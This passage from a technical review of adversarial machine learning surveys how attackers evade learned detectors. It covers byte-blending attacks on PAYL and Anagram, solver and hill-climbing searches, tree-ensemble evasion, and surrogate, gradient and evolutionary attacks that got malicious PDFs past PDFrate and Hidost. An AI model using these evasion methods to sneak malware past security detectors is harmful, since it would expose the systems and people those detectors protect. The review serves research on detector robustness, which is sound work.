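The richer features barely helped. Blended packets scored higher on byte pairs, but so did normal packets, because there are so many possible pairs that normal traffic also differs from the averages. For 1,460-byte packets, keeping false alarms at 1% meant raising the threshold from 82 to 531, which cancelled most of the gain.

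PAYL's developers had expected trouble. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, admit that they and most other researchers suspected that attacks which imitate normal traffic could easily blind it. Responding to an earlier version of the blending attack, they turned to longer sequences of bytes. There are about a trillion possible five-byte sequences, and a packet contains only a thousand or so, so measuring their frequencies is hopeless. Their new detector, Anagram, records only which sequences occurred in training, and scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new:

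score = (number of new sequences) / (total number of sequences).

In one test, Anagram with five-byte sequences detected all the worms and other attacks and raised false alarms on about 0.006% of normal packets. A version that used frequencies raised about 14 times as many false alarms.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the blending attack to Anagram by padding its packets with long web addresses from the target site, which contain only familiar sequences. In the version with the most room, padding could fill 1,191 of the 1,460 bytes in each packet. The rest had to hold the encrypted code and the means to decrypt it, and at least 15–20% of the sequences in each packet still belonged to code. Anagram caught every variant, although in the worst case this meant false alarms on about 0.1% of normal packets.

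This is good evidence that the defence works against padding, but the attacker had not tried to disguise the code itself as familiar five-byte sequences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that he would try this next and argue that it would be harder. How much harder depends on how much computation it requires.

### Optimal blending is NP-complete, and solvable

In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) studied this problem for the broad class of detectors that can be represented as finite automata. An automaton reads a packet byte by byte and moves between states along permitted transitions. In a detector based on byte pairs, the state is the last byte read, and a transition is permitted if the pair occurs in normal traffic. The attacker looks for an encryption key such that the automaton lets through both the key and the code encrypted with it.

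Trying every key is infeasible. One common encryption method, with a 64-byte key and 86 different bytes in normal traffic, has about 10¹²⁴ possibilities. Fogla and Lee prove that no method of finding an evasion can be fast on every case unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

Fogla and Lee's proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. The proof turns any such list into a blending problem. Each variable becomes a byte of attack code that the key can replace with either of two normal bytes, one standing for true and the other for false. Each condition becomes three bytes of code and a section of the automaton that lets through only the replacements that satisfy it. A key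 that gets the whole packet past the detector therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every condition.

The problem is hard because the same replacement applies wherever a byte occurs, so a choice that fixes one part of the packet can spoil another. Fogla and Lee argue that it stays hard even if the attacker tolerates a fixed share of forbidden transitions or accepts a match within a fixed margin of the best. Even deciding whether any blending attack exists is hard.

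Fogla and Lee then use the same connection in the other direction. An attacker can translate his blending problem into a form accepted by existing programs, which engineers have spent decades writing to solve large logic puzzles and scheduling problems. If the detector only permits or forbids transitions, the translation produces a satisfiability problem like 3-SAT. If the detector also uses frequencies, it produces an integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of whole-number variables subject to linear constraints. Each variable is 1 if the packet takes a certain transition and 0 otherwise, and the sum measures how far the packet deviates from the normal profile.

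Against PAYL with single bytes, a commercial solver took an average of 6.5 seconds on a laptop processor of the time to get within 0.2% of the optimum. The simple replacement method from the earlier blending attack was almost as good. Two packets of 730 bytes were enough to evade the detector at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

For byte pairs, Fogla and Lee used hill climbing. Their program starts with a random key, tries every value at one position, keeps the best, and moves to another. When no single change helps, it randomises a few positions and continues. A run of 25,000 steps took about ten minutes when the encryption replaced one byte with another, and a little over an hour with the other encryption method. Three packets of 730 bytes then evaded the detector. The program sometimes got stuck on a poor key, and for some packets of 418 bytes the older method did better. The obvious remedy is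 to restart the program or run it longer.

An attacker can also avoid the search by accepting a much longer attack. Fogla and colleagues prove that finding a one-for-one replacement that produces only normal byte pairs is NP-complete too. But they show how to construct an encoding that contains only normal pairs if the attacker may use several bytes to represent each piece of the original code. Fogla (2007) writes in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems* that generating an optimal blending attack is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), but that approximation algorithms produce working attacks.

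Fogla and Lee did not test Anagram. A detector that stores five-byte sequences is also an automaton, with the last four bytes as its state, so an attacker could give the problem to similar solvers. Fogla and Lee's experiments do not show whether a solver would find an answer in reasonable time, or whether one would fit in the space available in a packet.

### Evading ensembles of decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether feature 12 is above 0.3, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees to get a score. Small changes to an input usually leave every test result the same, so the score is nearly always flat around the attacker's input. When a result does change, the input can reach new leaves in several trees at once, some raising the score and others lowering it.

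Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that finding the smallest change to an input that evades such an ensemble is NP-hard. They too then use an integer-programming solver. Its variables record the answer to each question and which leaf the input reaches in each tree. The constraints keep the answers consistent and require the total score to cross the threshold, while the solver minimises the change to the input. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the solver found the optimal evasions, which showed that two common kinds of ensemble, boosted trees and random forests, were extremely easy to evade. They also offer a faster method for attackers who don't need the smallest possible change.

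### Why a worst-case proof is not security

An NP-hardness proof rules out a method that is fast on every instance of a problem (assuming, as most experts do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution), but it allows a method that is fast on nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Fogla and Lee's proof uses automata built to encode logic puzzles. PAYL's profile comes from web traffic, and nothing in the way people request web pages makes that profile resemble a difficult puzzle. The attacker also has some choice of instance, because if one piece of malicious code is hard to disguise, he can write another that does the same job.

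Many of these proofs also concern the best possible evasion, when a slightly worse one would serve. Suppose a spammer has to lower his message's score by 7 points and has three edits available:

- edit A lowers the score by 6 points and takes 5 minutes;
- edit B lowers it by 4 points and takes 4 minutes;
- edit C lowers it by 3 points and takes 3 minutes.

A simple rule is to start with the edit that gains the most per minute, which is A, and then add the quickest edit that completes the evasion. This gives A and C, which take 8 minutes, while the optimum, B and C, takes 7. With hundreds of possible edits, finding the exact optimum becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a spammer will hardly care if his edits take a minute longer than the optimum.

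Hardness of approximation only partly closes this gap. Fogla and Lee argue that even a near-optimal match is hard to find, but their argument still concerns worst cases, and on real traffic their solver came within 0.2% of the optimum in seconds.

Cryptographers ask for much more, because a cipher has to resist attack for nearly every key its users might generate. A cipher that could be broken for one key in a hundred would be worthless. So they look for problems whose typical instances seem hard, such as factoring the product of two large random primes, and make the instances large enough that the best known methods would take far too long. NP-hardness alone has proved a poor guide. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Within a few years Shamir found a fast way to break the basic version, because the instances it generated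 had a hidden structure that made them easy to solve.

The designer of a classifier has even less control over how hard evasions are to find, because the usual training methods choose weights, trees or profiles from data for accuracy, without regard to that difficulty. Some of the resulting search problems may be hard in typical cases too, but a proof of worst-case hardness gives no reason to expect it.

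### Building robustness on a cryptographic assumption

A classifier can have cryptographic security against evasion if its learning task is designed to allow it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks on which an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier with a small change, but one limited to polynomial time cannot without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

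The construction relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for an altered message is believed to be infeasible, even though such a signature exists. If every genuine input carries a signature of its own content, the classifier can detect tampering by checking that signature. A realistic attacker could not forge a new signature for the altered input, though one with unlimited computing power could.

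Conversely, Garg and colleagues prove that if there is any task on which limited attackers fail and unlimited ones succeed in this way, then some problems in NP are hard on average. The theorems about blending and tree ensembles establish only worst-case hardness, which would not be enough for such a task.

The construction also needs someone with the secret key to sign each input before an attacker can alter it. Ordinary email, files and network packets do not arrive with a signature that their content must match. Even if they did, a spammer could sign his own message like anyone else, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The classifier's features contribute nothing to this protection, so without the signature check the classifier can be as easy to fool as any other.

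## What borderline regions are and why complex features produce them

An attacker's search, however good, can succeed only if the classifier accepts some harmful inputs. Many of these inputs lie in borderline regions, where the classifier's verdict has only weak support. Support can be weak for several unrelated reasons, so a defender who watches for one can miss the others.

### Four kinds of borderline case

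Sometimes people disagree about the true class of an input, so better measurements can't settle it. For example, a customer who has forgotten signing up for a shop's newsletter may consider it spam, while another looks forward to the discounts.

Other inputs score near the threshold. SpamAssassin's default threshold is 5.0 points, so a message with 4.9 gets through, though matching one more weak rule would have stopped it. The message may still be an obvious advertisement to any reader.

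Groups of features can also give conflicting evidence. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 5 gives a message −6 points because its wording matches a bank's genuine notices, and +8 because its links and sending server resemble those of known fraudsters. The total is 2, so the filter accepts the message. If the links and server counted for +20, the total would be 14, well above the threshold, but the evidence would still conflict.

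Blind spots are regions without training data that the classifier nevertheless accepts as legitimate. For example, a PDF detector might add 2 points for each script in a file and subtract 0.1 for each page, because the malicious files in its training data were short, and flag any file that scores 5 or more. A one-page file with ten scripts scores 19.9 and is flagged. If the attacker adds 5,000 blank pages, the score drops to about −480 and the detector accepts the file, although no training file had more than 300 pages. Biggio and Roli explain that a learning algorithm can assign such an empty region to any class with hardly any effect on its training error. Most algorithms are designed for future inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

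These cases overlap, but none of them implies another. Debatable messages often score near the threshold because they resemble both classes. Features that disagree can cancel out and leave a middling score, and if the training data doesn't include that combination, the region may also be a blind spot. But blind spots can also lie far from the threshold. A defender who sent every file with a score between 4 and 6 to a human reviewer would miss the padded PDF, because it scores as more clearly harmless than any genuine file.

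### Harmful inputs with ordinary features

Some adversarial inputs lie outside borderline regions. If a harmful input x′ and a legitimate input z have the same feature list, so that φ(x′) = φ(z), every scoring function g gives them the same score, and the classifier can't flag one without flagging the other. Inspecting borderline regions won't reveal x′, because its features place it among ordinary legitimate data.

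Biggio and Roli describe the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network extracts features from each camera image, and a classifier uses them to recognise 28 objects. One version of this classifier rejected any image whose features were far from those of the training images. This helped against small changes to an image but caused some extra errors on unmodified images. Larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of whatever object the attacker had chosen, although the image still looked nothing like that object. In one example, the system mistakes a laundry detergent for a cup.

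The fault here lies in the feature map, which can place two images with nearly the same pixels far apart in feature space. Biggio and Roli therefore conclude that the designer has to retrain or redesign the deeper layers of the network. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about malicious files in Flash, a discontinued format for web animation. The features themselves are vulnerable if the malicious files' feature lists become indistinguishable from those of harmless files.

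Extra features can help with this problem, since any new measurement that differs between x′ and z lets the classifier separate them. But each new yes/no feature doubles the number of possible feature lists without doubling the training data.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose ten yes/no features vote on whether a message is spam, and the majority wins. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of votes. Of these, 252 split five to five and 420 split six to four one way or the other, so 672 combinations, or 65.6%, are within one vote of the midpoint. With 100 features, 96.5% of the combinations are within ten votes of the midpoint.

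In both cases the margin is a tenth of the features. If the margin stays at one vote, the share falls to 23.6% with 100 features. The typical distance from the midpoint grows more slowly than the number of features. It is about √n/2 votes, which is 1.6 votes for ten features and 5 for 100. This fits the earlier results, in which extra features hindered a spammer who edits words one at a time but helped an attacker who can shift every pixel.

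The number of feature combinations also soon exceeds any supply of training data. Thirty yes/no features have about 1.07 billion combinations, so a million training examples cover less than 0.1% of them even if no two are alike. The classifier has to generalise to the rest. This is easy for a weighted sum, since a million examples are plenty for estimating thirty weights. But when features interact, the data may contain no example of how a particular group of them combines.

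This way of counting treats all combinations as equally likely, whereas real inputs cluster. Suppose each trait appears in 80% of spam, independently of the others. With ten traits, 12% of spam messages fall within one vote of the midpoint. With 100 traits, only about four in a million fall within ten votes of it. The larger filter would therefore almost never meet a borderline case in ordinary mail, and it would do well in tests that used only such mail. But 96.5% of the possible combinations are still within ten votes of the midpoint, and an attacker who can build messages to match them can produce borderline cases deliberately.

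### Concentration of measure

The counts above are for a majority vote, but something similar happens with any classifier in a space of many dimensions. On an ordinary sphere with a radius of 1, the points in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. On the corresponding sphere in 1,000 dimensions, they cover at least 99.6%, an effect called concentration of measure. By a classical theorem, the hemisphere has the least area close to it of all regions that cover half the sphere, so a region of equal area with a more complicated boundary has at least as much area nearby.

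Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used such results to prove limits that apply to every classifier. In one of their theorems, an input consists of n measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns at most half of the space to a given class. Pick a random member of that class. With probability at least

1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n),

the classifier either already gets it wrong or will do so after a change to at most k of the measurements. U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the space, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole space. In that case, with 100 measurements, changing 30 of them is enough for more than 99.9% of inputs. With 10,000 measurements, changing 300 is enough. The necessary share falls from 30% to 3%, for the same reason that most voting combinations lie within a few multiples of √n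 of the midpoint.

The guarantee depends mostly on U. If a class occupies only a ten-thousandth of the space, U is at least 10,000, and the formula gives a negative number in both examples, which guarantees nothing. Real photographs occupy a far smaller share, since nearly every random grid of pixels looks like static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not constrain extremely concentrated classes. It might not constrain a classifier that can abstain on some inputs either, although an attacker could then push legitimate inputs into the region where it abstains.

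Like the results on search, the theorem assumes that the attacker can set each measurement freely. It also proves only that an evading input exists, not that the attacker can find it.

The theorem counts an altered input as adversarial even when the classifier is right to change its verdict. If an attacker alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, for example, a perfect classifier will change its verdict. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises other proofs that count only inputs the classifier gets wrong. These proofs start from a classifier that makes some errors and show that, in a sufficiently concentrated space, most inputs are a short distance from one it misclassifies.

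Shafahi and colleagues tested whether a larger number of measurements in itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged a standard set of handwritten digits from 28 pixels wide to 56 or 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. After ordinary training, classifiers for the larger images were far easier to fool. They proved that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's width, so this weakness came from the training rather than from a fundamental limit. With adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, each doubling of the width doubled the change that the classifiers could withstand, consistent with the proof.

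They then compared the digits at 56 pixels wide with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two have almost the same number of measurements, 3,136 and 3,072, but the photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to neighbouring pixels varying more independently in the photographs, which spreads the photographs over more of the space and makes U smaller.

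A designer can therefore add copies of an existing measurement without adding any fundamental vulnerability, but measurements that vary independently may add some. Dependence among features can make an attacker's edits harder. It also confines real inputs to a small part of the feature space, which weakens the guarantee that evasions lie near them but leaves the rest of the space without training data.

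*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes a method for estimating concentration from samples of real data, which can help test how far these theorems explain the failures of actual classifiers. The results suggest that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that more robust ones may be possible. The remaining vulnerability has to come from what the classifiers learn.

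### Fragile features or plain errors

Adversarial inputs can look like evidence that a classifier has learned nonsense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they often exploit patterns that are real and useful but easy to disturb. Let y be the true class, written as +1 or −1, and let f be a feature scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

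E[y·f(x)] > 0,

which means that its sign tends to match the class. It is robustly useful if this remains true when the attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A fragile feature helps a model classify inputs, but small changes to an input can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but tiny changes to the pixels can add or remove it. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so models learn to use fragile features as readily as robust ones.

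To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph of, say, a dog, changed it slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new classifier on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes had been meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than chance (10%).

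The new classifier reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original set. In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats from the small changes to pictures of dogs. Goh found that the changes also leak a small amount of robust information, which may explain a little of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the result with fixed labels, because robust features there point to the wrong class.

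In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and attacked photographs. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on which patterns the data contains, even when the training method stays the same.

When an image of a dog is altered to pass as a cat, its fragile features indicate a cat and its robust ones a dog, and the classifier gives the fragile ones too much weight. This would also explain why an input built to fool one classifier often fools another, because classifiers trained separately on similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that those that learned most from them were also the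 easiest to fool with inputs built for a different network.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied that other adversarial inputs exploit plain errors. He searched for changes that would fool one target classifier while ten others, trained on the same photographs, still answered correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the altered photographs, using fixed wrong labels. The table compares his attack with a standard one under the same limit on the change to each pixel. The last column shows how accurately a new classifier, trained on the relabelled images, classified ordinary photographs.

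| Attack | Fools the target | Also fools a newly trained classifier | Accuracy after training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

His attack was almost as successful against the target, but it rarely worked on another classifier, and a new classifier could learn nothing useful from the attack's changes to the images. The new classifier's 2.5% accuracy is below chance because its training set labelled dogs as cats, so it learned to classify anything that looked like a dog as a cat.

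Nakkiran also constructed a task that, he argues, has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. Every image is all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a neural network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its classification of almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data, but to fit the mislabelled images it later had to learn a function that changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

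When people disagree about some inputs, their disagreement can create a second kind of borderline case, in which a classifier is unreliable on inputs that nobody would find debatable. This can happen when the training labels reflect the disagreement and a flexible classifier fits every label. Spam filters, for example, learn from what users report as spam, and users often disagree about whether newsletters count.

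Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes of vulnerability, and in their reply they accepted that Nakkiran's inputs exploit errors. They maintained that correcting such errors will not eliminate adversarial inputs, because the useful fragile features will remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's inputs do not transfer and that a new classifier learns nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile features.

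The formal definition of a fragile feature remains disputed. Nakkiran considers it empty because every data distribution has features that satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that it admits artificial cases, such as a robust feature combined with a useless fragile one, but say that their experiments rule these out, since a classifier that relied on them would have failed on the ordinary photographs. The experimental evidence is stronger than the definition. Together, the experiments show that both kinds of adversarial input exist, and that a standard attack tends to find ones that involve useful features.

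### Interference between stored features

Neither side of that dispute explains what happens inside the network when an attack succeeds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace some attacks to how networks store features. A network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Networks often store more than d features, so some of the directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition.

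Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i in an input and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where vⱼ·vᵢ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the direction for "cup" by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the reading for "cup". An attacker who raises all 50 to a strength of just 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if the picture showed an actual cup. Ordinary pictures rarely contain so many unrelated features at once, so training gives the network little reason to guard against the combination.

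Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since a formula gives the correct class, they could check whether a change that altered the network's verdict had also altered the truth, which is rarely possible with photographs. They could also calculate the best attack. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each measurement i by an amount δᵢ proportional to

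vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that measurement and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions it uses to read off the two classes. A measurement that has nothing to do with either class is still worth changing if its direction overlaps with theirs.

A standard attack that did not use this formula found almost the same changes. The cosine similarity between the attack's changes and the calculated ones (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network stored all the classes at right angles to one another, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input, because any change that altered the network's classification also altered the correct answer. The more similarly two networks arranged their features, the more often an attack made for one worked on the other, with success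 rates rising from 5% to 98%.

The evidence from real photographs is less direct. In an earlier version of the paper, the same team forced the ten classes of a CIFAR-10 network through a narrow final layer. Accuracy on unmodified photographs fell from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two. Robustness fell further, even after adjusting for the lost accuracy, and attacks transferred more easily. But the team had added the narrow layer, and nobody has a full list of an ordinary network's features or their directions.

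Some attacks work without overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues also studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a third. The network stored its features at right angles and was still easy to fool, although the attacks used inputs that didn't represent any actual number. Interference is therefore one of several sufficient causes of vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think that superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled how many were stored by varying how often each feature occurred. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite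 pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the average overlap between features.

Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, a widely used image network, with sparse autoencoders, which are tools meant to separate a network's internal values into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed those values more accurately in adversarially trained versions of the network, as one would expect if these versions contained less superposition. No one has a way to change the amount of superposition directly in such a network, so the experiment can't show that superposition made the ordinary version vulnerable. If they are right that it did, this would help explain why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unmodified inputs, since a network whose features are further apart has room for fewer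 of them.

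## How attackers find and use borderline regions

A borderline region helps attackers only if they can find it and build a working file that falls inside it. Detectors of malicious PDF files are a good test of whether they can. Four studies published between 2013 and 2017 tested attacks on closely related detectors, with less information available to the attacker in each successive study. In the first, the attacker could calculate with the scoring function itself, and in the last, the attacker learned only whether the detector accepted or rejected a file.

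### PDFrate and Hidost

A PDF file is a tree-like structure of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to one another. A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, often with a script. Early detectors examined the scripts, but some malicious files have none and others hide theirs. PDFrate and Hidost instead examine the structure of the whole file, on the assumption that malware authors put files together differently from people who write documents.

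PDFrate, which Smutz and Stavrou presented in 2012 and ran as an online service, computes 202 features of a file, such as how many fonts it contains, where its images are and how long the author's name is. It classifies the file with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training files. The file's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the usual threshold is 0.5. The features depend heavily on one another. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, give the example of adding lower-case letters to the author's name. This lengthens the name and so enlarges the file, which shifts the relative position of any form inside it. PDFrate measures all of these.

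Hidost is the detector that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013 and could hardly evade themselves. Each of its 6,087 features records whether a file has an object at a particular place in the tree, such as /Root/Pages. The score comes from an SVM with a nonlinear formula:

g(x) = b + the sum over stored training files i of αᵢyᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Each term measures how similar the new file x is to a stored file xᵢ. The label yᵢ is +1 for malicious files and −1 for legitimate ones, the weights αᵢ and the constant b come from training, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Hidost flags a file if the total is positive. The effect of adding an object depends on which stored files the rest of the file resembles, so no feature has a fixed weight.

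Both detectors have many features and a nonlinear score, and their designers had considered evasion. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes a further test of Hidost, in which its designers tried what they called the strongest conceivable mimicry attack. The number of malicious files that Hidost missed rose from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Several early studies assumed that an attacker could only add objects to a PDF.

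### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the scoring function can calculate how fast the score would change if he changed each feature slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and its largest entries show which edits pay best. The method that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 uses the gradient to solve the problem

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰,

where x⁰ is the feature list of the original malicious file. They tested it on detectors simpler than PDFrate and Hidost, whose features count about 100 keywords that name the types of object in a file. The distance d is the number of keywords the attacker adds, d_max is the most he may add, and the condition x ≥ x⁰ means that he may not remove any. The program takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, returns to the nearest permitted point if it has gone too far, recalculates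 the gradient and continues until the score stops improving.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the attack adds the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reaches the maximum count, then moves to the next. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM. An SVM with the same kind of nonlinear score as Hidost was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust still.

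The neural networks had an advantage that had little to do with security. Their final step squeezes the score g into the range from 0 to 1, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. A file that the network scores as almost certainly malicious therefore lies in a flat region, and the search stopped after a few steps.

The nonlinear SVM has flat regions too. With γ = 0.01, a stored file at a distance of 10 still contributes 37% of its weight, but one at a distance of 30 contributes about 0.01%. A file that resembles nothing in the training data therefore scores almost exactly b, and small changes to it barely affect the score. If b is negative, the region is a blind spot where the detector accepts the file. If b is positive, the detector rejects it, and the attacker can't use the score to work out which small changes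 would help.

To keep the search out of such empty regions, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · the sum over n legitimate files i of k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The function k is largest when x equals the legitimate file xᵢ and decreases as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates the density of legitimate files around x, and λ sets its weight. Where g is flat, the second term still moves the search towards legitimate files, and the score usually drops once the search gets near them.

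With the density term, the attack succeeded much more often against the neural networks and also did better against some of the nonlinear SVMs. A defender who had tried only the plain search would have chosen the neural network because it seemed more robust than it was. The extra term hindered the attack against the linear SVM, since the plain search already took the shortest route and the detour used up permitted edits. In an example with handwritten digits, the attack without the density term turned a 3 into an image that a classifier labelled a 7 but that hardly looked like one, while adding the term produced a recognisable mixture of the two digits.

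The term also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate, an approximation of the target. A file that exploits a blind spot in the surrogate may not fool the target, but any reasonably accurate surrogate will agree with the target about files that resemble legitimate ones. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 files, a fifth of the number used for the target, and found them nearly as useful to the attacker as the real scoring function.

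Xu and colleagues point out that these experiments changed only feature lists and produced no actual PDF files. The attacks were probably feasible, since keyword counts are easy to raise in a real file, but the experiments did not show whether the same approach would work on features as entangled as PDFrate's.

### Attacking a surrogate

The score of a tree ensemble like PDFrate is flat almost everywhere, so it has no usable gradient. In their 2014 attack on the online service, Šrndić and Laskov therefore ran the gradient search on surrogate models and submitted the finished files to PDFrate.

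They rebuilt 135 of PDFrate's 202 features from published descriptions, and their software could alter 68 of them, 33 of these only by increasing their values. It inserted dummy content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counts, which left the malicious part of the file unchanged. They used two attacks. One was the gradient search with the density term, run on an SVM. The other, mimicry, copied as many feature values as possible from a legitimate file. It tried 30 legitimate files as models for each malicious one and kept the result that best evaded a local classifier.

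The test files were 100 malicious PDFs from PDFrate's own training data, and PDFrate had scored all but three of them at 100%. An attacker who knew only the features, and had to collect his own training files, lowered the median score to about 34% with the gradient search and 42% with mimicry. Also having PDFrate's training data and learning algorithm lowered the median only about six percentage points further, to 28%. In every attack variant except the weakest, at least three-quarters of the files scored below 50%.

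The surrogate didn't have to be accurate. The SVM trained on the attacker's own files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the attack had modified them. But a poor surrogate makes the attacker overconfident. For one set of files, a local random forest gave a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave 37%. The attacker can compensate by pushing the surrogate's score well past the threshold.

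The dependence among PDFrate's features often kept the attacker from getting the values he wanted, but it did not prevent the attack. In one case the search returned an empty author field and a file size of −426,760 bytes as targets, while the finished file had an 11-character author field and a size of 26,782 bytes. Šrndić and Laskov did not try to work out these side effects beforehand. They translated the features one by one, ignored impossible values and hoped the result would be close enough, which it usually was.

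Šrndić and Laskov suggest that an attack built for an SVM can work on a random forest because many learning methods pick up the same statistical patterns, much as image classifiers share fragile features. Xu and colleagues observe that most malicious PDFs in the training archive contain no fonts, because their creators didn't add any text, while almost all legitimate PDFs have them. Each learning method will therefore treat fonts as a sign of a harmless file, even if it combines them with other features in a different way. An attack should fail to transfer if its edits don't change any feature the target measures.

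PDFrate's designers had anticipated one form of evasion, in which the attacker gives the six most informative features random values typical of legitimate files. To counter it, they altered some of the malicious training files in the same way before training. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this with ten features and confirmed that it stopped the expected attack. But the same retrained detector's accuracy fell below 10% against their own mimicry attack. When they retrained it on mimicry files instead, it resisted mimicry.

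The attack that the defence was designed to stop was also not much of a threat. It did serious damage when the researchers edited feature lists directly, but very little when they modified real files, because their software could change only five of the ten features and each change disturbed others. The defence still left the detector open to a different attack that was feasible in practice.

### Random edits guided by the score

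Xu and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attacker know the features. The attacker needs to know only that the detector looks at the file's structure, and sees the score of each file he submits. They attacked Šrndić and Laskov's copy of PDFrate, which has 135 features, and the original Hidost model.

The search imitates biological evolution. The program makes 48 copies of a malicious file and changes each object in them with a probability of one in ten. A change either deletes the object, replaces it or inserts another after it, with new objects taken from three legitimate PDFs. Many of the variants no longer work, so the program opens each one with a real PDF reader in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and checks whether it contacts the same internet addresses as the original. It discards the broken variants and makes further random changes to the remaining ones with the best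 scores, for up to 20 generations. It also records successful sequences of edits and tries them on other files.

The search found an evasion for every one of the 500 files, against both detectors.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest successful sequence of edits | 354 | 85 |
| Files whose evasions also fooled the other detector | 2 | 388 |

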